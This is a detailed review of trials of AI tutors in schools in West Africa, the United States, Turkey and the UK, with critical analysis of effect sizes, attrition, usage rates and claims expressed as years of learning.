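According to attendance records, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15. In the company's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) contrasts the 69% with the 5% typical of voluntary educational technology. The comparison isn't fair, because these pupils used Gemini in timetabled lessons with a teacher in charge. It does suggest that scheduling matters, given how little pupils in American schools have used AI tutors. The hours also measure only attendance, and because pupils worked in pairs, one could be present while the other did most of the work.

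Google and Fab AI also report that completing the 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD. Dividing the average effect by the share of pupils who completed the 12 hours gives a similar figure (0.258 / 0.69 ≈ 0.37). This method attributes the whole benefit to those pupils, as if someone who attended for 11 hours had learned nothing. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, which implies only 0.19 SD from 12 hours. The average effect of 0.258 SD is a safer guide than either estimate.

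Another Gemini model classified 76% of Gemini's messages in the transcripts as asking guiding questions and 2% as giving direct solutions. Teachers in the focus groups liked this style, though one found the lessons hard to manage, with pupils shouting "Mister, please come and help me here" from all sides.

### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Pupils who started with stronger maths gained more. The researchers estimated this with a model in which

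effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score

The 0.250 is the effect for a pupil whose starting score is zero, so it describes an average pupil only if the average score was zero. It very nearly was. The comparison classes averaged 0.086 and the Gemini classes −0.081, which together make about 0.004. The scale's unit is also slightly larger than the real spread of starting scores, which was about 0.85 within each group. The table gives the results both ways:

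| Pupil's starting score | Effect, taking one SD as 1 unit | Effect, taking one SD as 0.85 units |
|---|---|---|
| One SD below average | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One SD above average | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The stronger pupil gained at least five times as much as the weaker one. The weaker pupil may have gained modestly, gained nothing or lost slightly, since a rough interval for that result runs from −0.2 to 0.3 SD. The difference between the two pupils is much clearer, because the interval for the 0.195 estimate runs from 0.074 to 0.315.

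The same model shows how much the gap grew. Take two pupils in the same school and grade who started two units apart. The model predicts that they would finish 0.37 units apart after ordinary lessons and 0.76 units apart after lessons with Gemini. (Both gaps are far below two units largely because a single test measures skill imprecisely, so very high and very low scores tend to move back towards the average.)

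Neither the final analysis plan nor the earlier *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)* listed starting maths skill among the subgroups to compare. Unplanned comparisons often produce patterns by chance. This one is probably real, since the evidence is strong (*p* = 0.002) and Google had no reason to look for an unwelcome result.

It's less certain that strong pupils gained more than weaker pupils in the same classroom. The effect was 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7, so all of the average benefit came from grade 8. Both grades took the same tests, and grade 8 pupils presumably started with higher scores. About a third of the variation in starting scores was between classrooms, mostly because schools and grades differed. Strong pupils may therefore seem to have gained more partly because the lessons worked better in grade 8 or in stronger schools. Comparing pupils only with their own classmates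 could test this. The small loss in grade 7 is also doubtful, because 16 classrooms are too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable.

Google and Fab AI call the widening gap a common pattern, in which "new tools frequently widen achievement gaps rather than close them". They don't expect more capable models to fix it, and think the solution depends on how teachers and designers plan the lessons. They suspect that the main barriers are motivation, digital skills and reading.

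So far, their data give little support to the reading explanation. Eleven teachers described pupils struggling to read Gemini's replies or to write a clear question, but pupils who started with better English did not gain noticeably more from the lessons, perhaps because most pupils found the English hard. The baseline survey also asked about pupils' homes and their familiarity with digital devices, but the report doesn't break down results by either, so it is unclear whether pupils from poorer families gained less.

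How pupils were paired may partly explain this. Nine teachers mentioned pairing a strong pupil with a weak one, which works well if the strong pupil explains the work but badly if that pupil does all the thinking. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't link a conversation to one pupil's test score. A later trial could randomly assign pupils to partners of similar or different ability.

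### Nigeria: an after-school programme with Copilot

A World Bank team ran the Nigerian trial with money from the Mastercard Foundation. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on English topics from the national curriculum, using Microsoft Copilot, a closed service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the first prompt, walked around the room and kept pupils on task.

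The final test was mostly English but also asked about AI and basic digital skills. The effects on each part were different:

| Measure | Intent-to-treat effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| English | 0.24 (0.23 in the paper's summary) |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 |
| School's own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 |

Pupils would naturally learn something about chatbots from using one for six weeks, so the English result measures the programme better than the 0.31 for the whole test. The school exam is even more persuasive because the schools ran it independently of the programme and it covered the whole year's work.

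However, only 64% of the 657 pupils assigned to the programme and 50% of the 671 assigned to the comparison group took the final test. The absence of so many comparison pupils would have made the programme look worse than it was if those pupils were mostly weak, and better if they were mostly strong.

De Simone and colleagues used a standard method to set limits on this bias and concluded that the overall effect was between 0.26 and 0.33 SD. That range looks surprisingly narrow. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% of the programme's test-takers to equalise turnout lowers that group's average by nearly 0.4 SD, enough to eliminate the gain. This case is extreme and unlikely, but it shows that the result depends on assumptions about who stayed away. Leaving out one large school, which has about a third of the pupils, also halves the overall effect to 0.16 SD.

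On average, girls gained 0.38 SD while boys showed no gain (−0.04 SD, with a wide margin of error). The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post about the results, presents the girls' larger gains as a sign that AI could narrow gender gaps. The paper is more cautious, because more than three-quarters of the pupils were girls and one girls-only school had started well behind the others, so the difference may partly reflect that school. In Sierra Leone, the effect was only slightly larger for girls, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

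As in Sierra Leone, pupils who started with higher scores gained more. A pupil with an average score on the previous term's exam gained about 0.31 SD on the whole test, compared with 0.46 SD for a pupil one SD above average and 0.16 SD for a pupil one SD below. So weaker pupils probably benefited, but they fell further behind the stronger ones.

The Nigerian trial is the only one of the three with results by family wealth, and pupils from better-off homes gained more. De Simone and colleagues heard that some of the poorest pupils had hardly used a computer before. Those pupils also attended slightly fewer sessions. Flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept many pupils away, and such jobs are presumably more common in poor families. The trial also did not include pupils at schools without a computer lab, or the 48% of eligible pupils who didn't sign up.

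### Ghana: a maths tutor on WhatsApp

The Ghanaian trial dates from 2023, when few schools had tried tutors based on language models. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Rori offered more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. Pupils who got stuck received a hint, then a worked solution. Language models helped Rori interpret what pupils typed and chat with them about their goals. The paper doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether they were open.

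Rising Academies, the school network that makes Rori, provided the 11 schools and employed one of the authors. The researchers randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, and the other six to continue without it. Between February and August, pupils with Rori improved on average from 20.3 to 25.4 correct answers out of 35, and the others from 20.2 to 22.3. Pupils with Rori therefore gained three more correct answers than the others, equivalent to 0.36 standard deviations.

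This result is much less certain than the paper's *p* < 0.001 suggests, because Henkel and colleagues randomised whole schools but analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. There were about 43 pupils per school. If the correlation between schoolmates' progress were 0.1, the 477 pupils would provide only as much information as 92 unrelated ones, and the confidence interval for the gain would be about zero to six questions instead of two to four.

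About 30% of the pupils with Rori missed the final test, compared with 20% of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. The trial is better read as an encouraging early sign than as evidence that Rori worked better than Gemini or Copilot.

### What the comparison pupils were doing

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because each trial compared AI with something different:

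| | Sierra Leone, 2025 | Nigeria, 2024 | Ghana, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro (closed) | Copilot with GPT-4 (closed) | Rori (models not named) |
| Time with AI | Two of four weekly maths lessons | Up to 18 hours after school | One hour a week in study hall |
| Comparison pupils | Ordinary maths lessons | No after-school programme | Study hall without Rori |
| Extra time on the subject | None | Up to 18 hours | About an hour a week |
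| Effect (SD) | 0.26 | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | 0.36 |

In Nigeria, pupils in the programme got up to 18 more hours of English than the comparison group. Some would have improved just by spending that time reading with a teacher. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the result, since earlier studies found that human tutoring does little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. But the programme had 55 tutors and monitors, including back-up staff, for 657 pupils, or one adult for every 12. Few schools that are short of teachers could provide that many adults. De Simone and colleagues suggest adding a group that teachers tutor without technology, which would show whether the gains came from the AI or from the extra teaching.

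De Simone and colleagues cite a study in India by Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in which an after-school programme raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. It used older adaptive software with no language model. The programme ran for longer than the Nigerian one, but its results suggest that much of the benefit may come from practice at the right level, which free teaching software might also provide.

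The Sierra Leone trial deals with the problem of time much better, because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons and the total hours stayed the same. But it can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets, the pair work on devices and the four-step lesson plan, none of which the comparison classes had. Some teachers also used Gemini to prepare their own lessons, and one learned from it that the zero in a number is called a "placeholder". Pupils may have benefited from a better-prepared teacher as well as from the conversations with Gemini.

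Some of this help probably reached the comparison classes, since many teachers taught both kinds of class and colleagues compared methods. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. The Nigerian result may also be an underestimate, because some teachers let comparison pupils into the sessions.

The comparison classes in Sierra Leone also made almost no measurable progress over the term, with scores rising by 0.007 SD, give or take about 0.18. Gemini therefore replaced lessons from which pupils were learning very little, at least as measured by the test. This is encouraging for a ministry with many such schools, but a school where ordinary lessons work well would have more to lose by giving up half of them.

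### From 0.258 SD to "1.2 to 1.7 years"

Ghahramani describes the Sierra Leone result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. The figure comes from dividing the effect by the amount that pupils usually learn in a year. Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, estimated this amount at between 0.15 and 0.21 SD in low- and middle-income countries, so the calculation is

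0.258 / 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years and 0.258 / 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

The range reflects only the choice of divisor, not the uncertainty in the estimated effect. Applying the same method to the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 0.1 to 3.3 years.

The conversion has deeper problems. Evans and Yuan measured literacy, while the trial tested maths. Pupils took the trial's test within days of their last lesson, and half of the questions covered what they had just studied. A year of schooling covers far more topics, and some of what pupils learn lasts. No one has yet shown how much these pupils remembered a few months later.

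Converting a gain into years of schooling also gives a larger number where schools are worse. If pupils learn 0.05 SD in a year, a gain of 0.258 SD is equivalent to about five years of schooling, though they have learned no more than pupils with the same gain elsewhere. Measured against the comparison classes' progress of 0.007 SD, eight weeks of Gemini would be equivalent to 37 terms. In *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning*, Pane and Baird (2019) made a similar objection after a conversion gave 276 years, and said researchers should stop using such conversions altogether.

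The other two trials used different methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Google's, even when they look similar. The Nigerian team's "1.5 to 2 years" combines 1.5 years for English with 2 years for the whole test, which included questions about AI that ordinary English lessons don't cover. Using the larger of the two figures for a year's learning, the English gain would be 1.1 years. In Ghana, the researchers compared the three extra questions gained by pupils using Rori with the two gained by other pupils between the tests, and called the difference about a year.

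De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of the programme, with perfect attendance, would raise scores by 2.2 SD, assuming each session adds as much as the last. By the usual conversion, that is 11 to 15 years of schooling in one year. More plausibly, the gains would level off.

Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are also hard to compare across studies. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, draws on 197 studies of early reading and finds that one extra word read per minute was equivalent to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. Studies can address this by also reporting what pupils can do. The Ghanaian paper's three extra correct answers out of 35 are easy to understand, but the Sierra Leone report has no equivalent figure.

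### Did it matter that the models were closed?

Using an open model would have saved the schools little money. The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per pupil for six weeks, not counting electricity or school buildings, even though Copilot was free. The money went on training, staff, equipment and lesson materials, which a programme using an open model would also need. The model also accounted for very little of the cost of the text-message service PROMPTS.

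Closed models seem to handle some local languages, which weakens what might have been a stronger reason to use open ones. One teacher in Sierra Leone reported that Gemini offered to explain the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and then did so. This single anecdote doesn't show how good the Krio was, but closed models also did well in Kinyarwanda in the Rwandan study.

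The trial's clearest disadvantages were about control and access. Only pupils aged 13 or over could use Gemini, and the researchers left out some classrooms with many younger pupils because the schools had nowhere else to put those pupils. Google changed the model two-thirds of the way through, which is realistic but makes it impossible to tell which version helped. Nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply. A small open-weight model on the devices could keep working without a connection, but it would probably be a weaker tutor, and the devices would still need power to charge.

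The research was also only partly open. Fab AI promised in its plan to publish the analysis code, but in May 2026 the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where researchers record their trials, listed neither code nor data as available. Outside checks are especially useful here because Google funded the work along with its charitable arm, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation, and a Google researcher led the writing of the report.

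Google has released its teacher-training guide and a playbook for running quick trials. Another team could use them to compare Gemini with an open-weight model, giving each to half of its classrooms with the same tablets and lesson plans. This would need many more schools than the Sierra Leone trial, which was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.257 SD. Detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between two tutors would take about 320 classrooms.

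## What happens when struggling students are given an AI tutor?

In the West African trials, pupils spent the lesson working with the AI tutor. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, pupils who were behind in maths had an AI tutor alongside their practice exercises for two school years and could choose when to ask it for help, but most seldom did. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found a small gain in maths but doubt that the AI caused it.

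### The Khanmigo trial

Hamilton County's schools hold daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, usually for groups of four to eight pupils with a teacher or specialist. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades, which gave them 53 clusters. Pupils in the chosen grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, which set exercises at each pupil's level, and could chat with its tutor, Khanmigo. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo on GPT-4, a closed model, and designed it to reply with hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

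The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year (95% interval roughly −0.01 to 0.13). The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme became more effective. On the trial's main measure, growth within a term, the effect was slightly firmer, at 1.3 percentile ranks per term, and borderline statistically significant.

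These pupils started about 0.8 SD below the average for their grade, so a year of the programme closed about a tenth of that gap at best. Among them, pupils eligible for free or cheaper school meals gained about as much as the others, and so did pupils with lower starting scores, though the trial could have missed modest differences. The test may also favour Khan Academy, because the website uses pupils' test results to choose their exercises. Tennessee's state test has no such link, but Oreopoulos and Low were still waiting for its results in August 2026.

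In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on a larger figure, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. Pupils leave remedial maths once their scores are high enough, and those in the programme's grades spent only about 60% of the second year in remedial classes, so Oreopoulos and Low divided 0.084 by 0.6 to get ≈ 0.14.

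Khan describes the figure as the result for pupils who stayed in the classes all year, but nobody measured those pupils separately. Oreopoulos and Low avoided that comparison because it would have left out the pupils who had improved most. Their division also assumes that pupils got no benefit from the programme after leaving remedial maths. If some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 SD is too high. Khan's point that most comparison classes used rival software is stronger. It means the trial measured Khan Academy's advantage over its rivals, not its whole benefit.

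### Why the AI probably didn't cause the gain

The two groups used different practice software, which chose exercises in different ways, and only one group had an AI tutor, so the trial can't isolate the tutor's effect. Oreopoulos and Low use other evidence to judge it.

Pupils practised for about 11 hours in the second year, and each hour in the trial added roughly 0.007 SD. Oreopoulos and Low compare this with Eames and colleagues (2026), who studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo and found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that used their practice time best. The trial's figure falls between the two, so practice alone could explain the gain. But the margin of error on the trial's figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, so the tutor may also have contributed.

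Stronger evidence comes from the records of what pupils typed. Of 563 pupils in the second year, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil contacted it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly short:

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
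| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", other low-effort replies and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

Pupils sent an average of about 24 messages with questions or reasoning over the school year. This may understate how much they were thinking, because Khanmigo asks short questions that can often reasonably be answered without explanation. Still, it would be surprising if so little conversation had produced most of the gain.

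Pupils who mastered more skills each week also improved more. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, the number of chats made no difference. This is weaker evidence, because keen pupils probably practise more and also learn more for other reasons.

The programme was nevertheless good value. It cost about $15 per pupil per year and used sessions that the district already staffed. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

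### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan had already reached a similar view of Khanmigo. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, comparing the chatbot to a tutor waiting at the back of a classroom for pupils to come over. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of pupils with access engage with Khanmigo. Far more pupils, 96%, tried it in Tennessee, probably because they had set times for practice and an adult in the room.

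Khan Academy gave its school districts a redesigned version of Khanmigo in summer 2026, after the trial had ended. The new version guides pupils through assignments and offers help without waiting for a question. According to Khan in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, it also asks pupils how they arrived at an answer, though they can still ignore it.

Making the chatbot more prominent may not be enough. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. The full redesign goes further, so it may do better.

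A companion experiment in the same district had more encouraging results. Oreopoulos and other colleagues built their own maths program, in which a chatbot appeared without pupils asking for it and pupils had to answer correctly before moving on. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that pupils with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately. A week later, without AI, they were slightly more likely than other pupils to answer similar questions correctly. Oreopoulos and Low call this later gain small and imprecise. Requiring correct answers also made the setting much more controlled than it is for most pupils with a laptop.

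### Minutes a week with a reading tutor

Low use isn't specific to Khanmigo or to maths. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in American districts, one in after-school clubs and the other during the school day. Over 80% of the pupils in the study were economically disadvantaged. The paper doesn't name the product, so readers can't tell whether its model was open.

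To test whether a person could get pupils to use the tutor more, the researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work on it alone and others in small groups with a human helper. The helpers were club staff in one district and older pupils in the other. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

| | After-school clubs | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the trial | 174 | 181 |
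| Working alone: share who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Working alone: average minutes per week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes per week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores (SD) | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The tutor's maker recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and the schools were supposed to provide two 30-minute sessions. Children used the tutor more when they had a helper, particularly during school, even though helpers spent up to half of each session talking with them. They also read 71% to 80% more stories. But the extra time came to only 22 minutes over the whole programme in the clubs and 98 minutes in the schools, so it isn't surprising that reading scores showed no clear change.

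These results are almost no evidence of whether the AI teaches reading well, since both groups had access to it and neither used it much. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. The researchers also don't know why so many children never logged on. Some may have found the tutor dull, and others may have been given something better to do by their teachers.

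Who used the tutor matters more for inequality. Among children working alone, those who used it tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. If the tutor does work, offering it for children to use alone would probably widen the gap between strong and weak readers. Some American states are spending millions of dollars on such products. Susanna Loeb, one of Robinson's co-authors, told LA School Report that no solid research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the US.

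### The 5 percent problem

Even before chatbots, few pupils used teaching software as much as recommended. Laurence Holt named this difficulty in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). In 2022, researchers at Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD for pupils who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of pupils did so. Makers of other maths programs reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for similarly small groups of heavy users.

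If the 0.26 SD was entirely due to Khan Academy and the other 95.3% of pupils gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 SD, about a fifth of the gain in Tennessee. Even this may be too high, since some of the heavy users would probably have improved just as much with a workbook.

A study of Zearn, another maths program, in Washington, DC found that its most frequent users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, though the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Holt suggests several possible causes, including teachers' commitment, help at home and software that suits strong pupils. One program, for example, told a 12-year-old to isolate a variable "using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations" and offered no way to look up what "isolate" meant.

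The Tennessee trial shows that schools can partly solve the problem by timetabling practice. Pupils in the timetabled sessions practised for about 30 minutes a week, close to the recommended amount, although pupils like them seldom practise voluntarily. Timetabling did much less to get them to use the chatbot, because it is harder for a teacher to make pupils curious about their mistakes than to make them do exercises.

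### When the tutor gives away the answer

Khanmigo would presumably be more popular if it simply answered the questions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested what can happen when AI does that. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes. Unlike the Tennessee trial, it didn't concentrate on pupils who were behind.

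Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took a short exam on similar problems without help. Each class had one of three kinds of support during practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had an ordinary chat with GPT-4. The rest had GPT-4 with safeguards, meaning its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem and required it to give hints without revealing the answer.

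An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results from which these scores out of 100 come:

| Support during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points (with an interval of about 1 to 10 points). The safeguards removed nearly all of this loss. Pupils who had them scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils with a textbook, but did no better in the exam.

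Pupils with the ordinary chat probably learned less because they copied its answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time, so its errors could also have misled pupils, but Bastani and colleagues concluded from the pattern of errors and messages that copying was the main cause. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so pupils who copy from them would get better practice marks and might be even less aware of what they hadn't learned. In the experiment, pupils with the ordinary chat didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the safeguards wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

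Both versions of GPT-4 made pupils' practice scores more equal, but exam scores were no more equal than in the classes without AI. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have wrongly thought that its weaker pupils were catching up.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the harm lasted or would have grown over a year. Staff also stopped pupils from opening other websites, but a guarded tutor in class offers little protection to a pupil who can use an ordinary chatbot at home.

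Bastani and colleagues' safeguards consisted of written instructions and material from the school's teachers, and did not require a special model. A school could give the same instructions and material to an open-weight model and publish them for others to reuse. The school would have to check that the model followed the instructions, because some of the open medical models did this badly after fine-tuning.

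### Putting the AI behind a human tutor

Two trials avoided the problem of pupils not asking for help by giving the AI to human tutors in online chats. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarises the larger one in *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. Stanford researchers ran that trial from March to May 2024. The summary doesn't name the model.

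The researchers randomly gave 388 of 783 online maths tutors a tool called Tutor CoPilot. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils, mostly aged 8 to 12, who were below grade level at nine schools serving many low-income families. The tool worked as follows:

1. A tutor who was unsure how to reply pressed a button.
2. Software removed names and sent the last ten messages to a language model.
3. The model suggested three replies. The tutor could also ask for a particular approach, such as a simpler question or a similar problem.
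4. The tutor chose a suggestion, edited it or asked for new ones, and then sent the reply to the pupil.

At the end of a lesson, pupils took a short quiz to show whether they were ready for the next topic:

| Pupils' tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |

Tutors with the AI tool were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. Tutors without it relied more on general encouragement. Some of the tool's suggestions were too advanced for the pupils, so tutors had to simplify them.

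Pupils with lower-rated tutors gained the most. With the tool, they did about as well as better tutors' pupils did without it. J-PAL's summary gives no margin of error for the difference between these groups, so this difference is less certain than the overall gain of 4 points. Pupils took the quiz immediately after the lesson, and the researchers hadn't designed the trial to measure effects on end-of-year tests. FEV Tutor, the company that employed the tutors, adopted the tool for all its sessions but was no longer active by January 2025.

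The second trial is reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi. It covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025. It tested LearnLM, a closed model that Google made by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, Eedi gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In about half of the chats, chosen at random, the tutor wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM drafted every message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

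Tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most a tiny change, and a later check found only five factual errors. Almost half of the tutors' edits changed the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described a typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

Pupils did about equally well on the original question whether their chat used LearnLM's drafts or was with a tutor alone. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% answered correctly after a chat that used LearnLM's drafts, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over tutors alone is promising, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points and so includes zero, which is too uncertain to support the paper's description of a "clear advantage".

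A qualified teacher checked every message, so the trial didn't test whether AI can be a reliable teacher "on its own", though the SCALE Initiative interprets the results as a sign that it can. The pupils may also have taken the chat more seriously because they expected a person to be there. Eedi opened a chat after a pupil made a mistake, so pupils didn't have to decide to ask for help, unlike those in Tennessee.

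### Is it fairer to help the tutor?

The case for using AI to help weaker tutors is fairly strong in principle. Tutor CoPilot, which assists tutors, made the biggest difference where the teaching was weakest. Chatbots for pupils tend to help those who already know what to ask. If poorer pupils are more likely to have inexperienced tutors, a tool like Tutor CoPilot would narrow the gap between them and richer pupils without requiring anything extra from the children.

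In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) is optimistic about both approaches and argues that humans and AI work best together. That may be right, but neither the Tutor CoPilot trial nor the LearnLM trial compared a human and AI together with AI alone. Robinson and colleagues did, and found no improvement in reading from adding a person, but their helpers didn't teach and the children hardly used the AI.

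Comparing Tutor CoPilot's 4 points with Khanmigo's 0.06 SD also doesn't show which works better, because a quiz on the lesson that has just finished is much easier to influence than a general maths test months later. The 17 tutors in the LearnLM trial were all experienced teachers, so it provides no evidence about weaker tutors.

Giving AI to adults can go wrong too. FutureEd reports on "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the GPT-4 experiment in Turkey, thinks teachers may have let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input from them. This is less likely with Tutor CoPilot, because the tutor is in the middle of a conversation and has to choose a reply that fits. But a tutor who is weak at maths may not notice a bad suggestion. In the clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers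 were only slightly better than chance at telling useful AI advice from the rest. Tutors would probably do better, because primary-school maths is easier to check than a diagnosis, but that needs testing with the least qualified tutors.

Tutor CoPilot's greatest limitation is that it helps only schools that have tutors. The model cost about $20 per tutor per year, but somebody also has to pay the tutor's salary, which is far larger. A school that can't afford more staff may reasonably prefer software that costs $15 per pupil.

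The choice is easier where an adult is already in the room. Hamilton County has one adult for every four to eight remedial pupils, so it could randomly assign groups to use Khan Academy alone, with the redesigned Khanmigo, or with an AI assistant for the teacher. All the groups would take the same test at the end of the year. The main technical obstacle is that Tutor CoPilot works from a typed chat, while classroom teachers mostly talk.

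## Does free and open teaching software work?

Schools that can't pay for tutors can still use free teaching software, and the best-tested examples are older than ChatGPT. "Free" and "open" can mean that a school is able to use a tool without paying, copy its code, reuse its lessons, check the data from its trials or download its model, but few projects allow all five.

| Project | What it is | What others can use or copy | Language model |
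|---|---|---|---|
| Global Learning XPRIZE | Tablet software for children with little schooling | The code that the finalists entered | None |
| ASSISTments | A maths homework website | The website, free of charge, and data from one trial | None in the trials |
| Aila | A lesson-planning assistant for teachers in the UK | The service, its code and a library of lessons | Closed |
| NILEAGI-SUB | A benchmark of Swahili school questions | The questions and the code | Compares eight open-weight models |
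| Sierra Leone trial materials | Guides for teachers and researchers | The guides | Closed |

### Tablets in Tanzanian villages

In 2014 the XPRIZE Foundation launched a competition for open-source software to help children in developing countries learn basic reading, writing and maths. According to EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019), 198 teams applied, and five finalists received $1 million each. The finalists' programs were adaptive but predated language models. The one from onebillion, a British non-profit, has thousands of activities, games and stories written in advance by people, and it picks each child's next activity based on how the child has done so far.

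The finalists tested their programs in Swahili on tablets donated by Google. *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, 2020) describes a 15-month independent evaluation with a comparison group. Evaluators tested over 2,000 children in 168 villages at the start and the end. XPRIZE's *Global Learning* says children in 141 villages received tablets, so the other 27 villages were presumably the comparison group.

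Two teams, onebillion and Kitkit School, shared the $10 million grand prize in May 2019. XPRIZE said that over 90% of the children couldn't read a single word of Swahili at the start, and that this share had halved by the end, so about 45% still couldn't read a word after 15 months with a tablet. The improvement also includes whatever the children would have learned without the tablets.

All five finalists' programs are open source, as Language Magazine reported, and XPRIZE says people in more than 55 countries used the winning software while schools were closed for COVID-19. This suggests that openness helped the software spread, though the number of countries doesn't measure how many children used it or what they learned. XPRIZE's open-source rule covered only the software that teams entered, so later versions may not be open.

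### onebillion's software in Malawi

Researchers have tested onebillion's program, onecourse, in Malawi since 2013. The first randomised trials lasted 8 and 14 weeks. Imagine Worldwide, which brings onecourse to Malawian schools, then ran an eight-month trial with second-grade pupils and reported the results in *Tablet-based Learning for Foundational Literacy and Math* (2020). Pupils with tablets improved significantly in reading and in some early maths skills, and girls and boys gained about equally.

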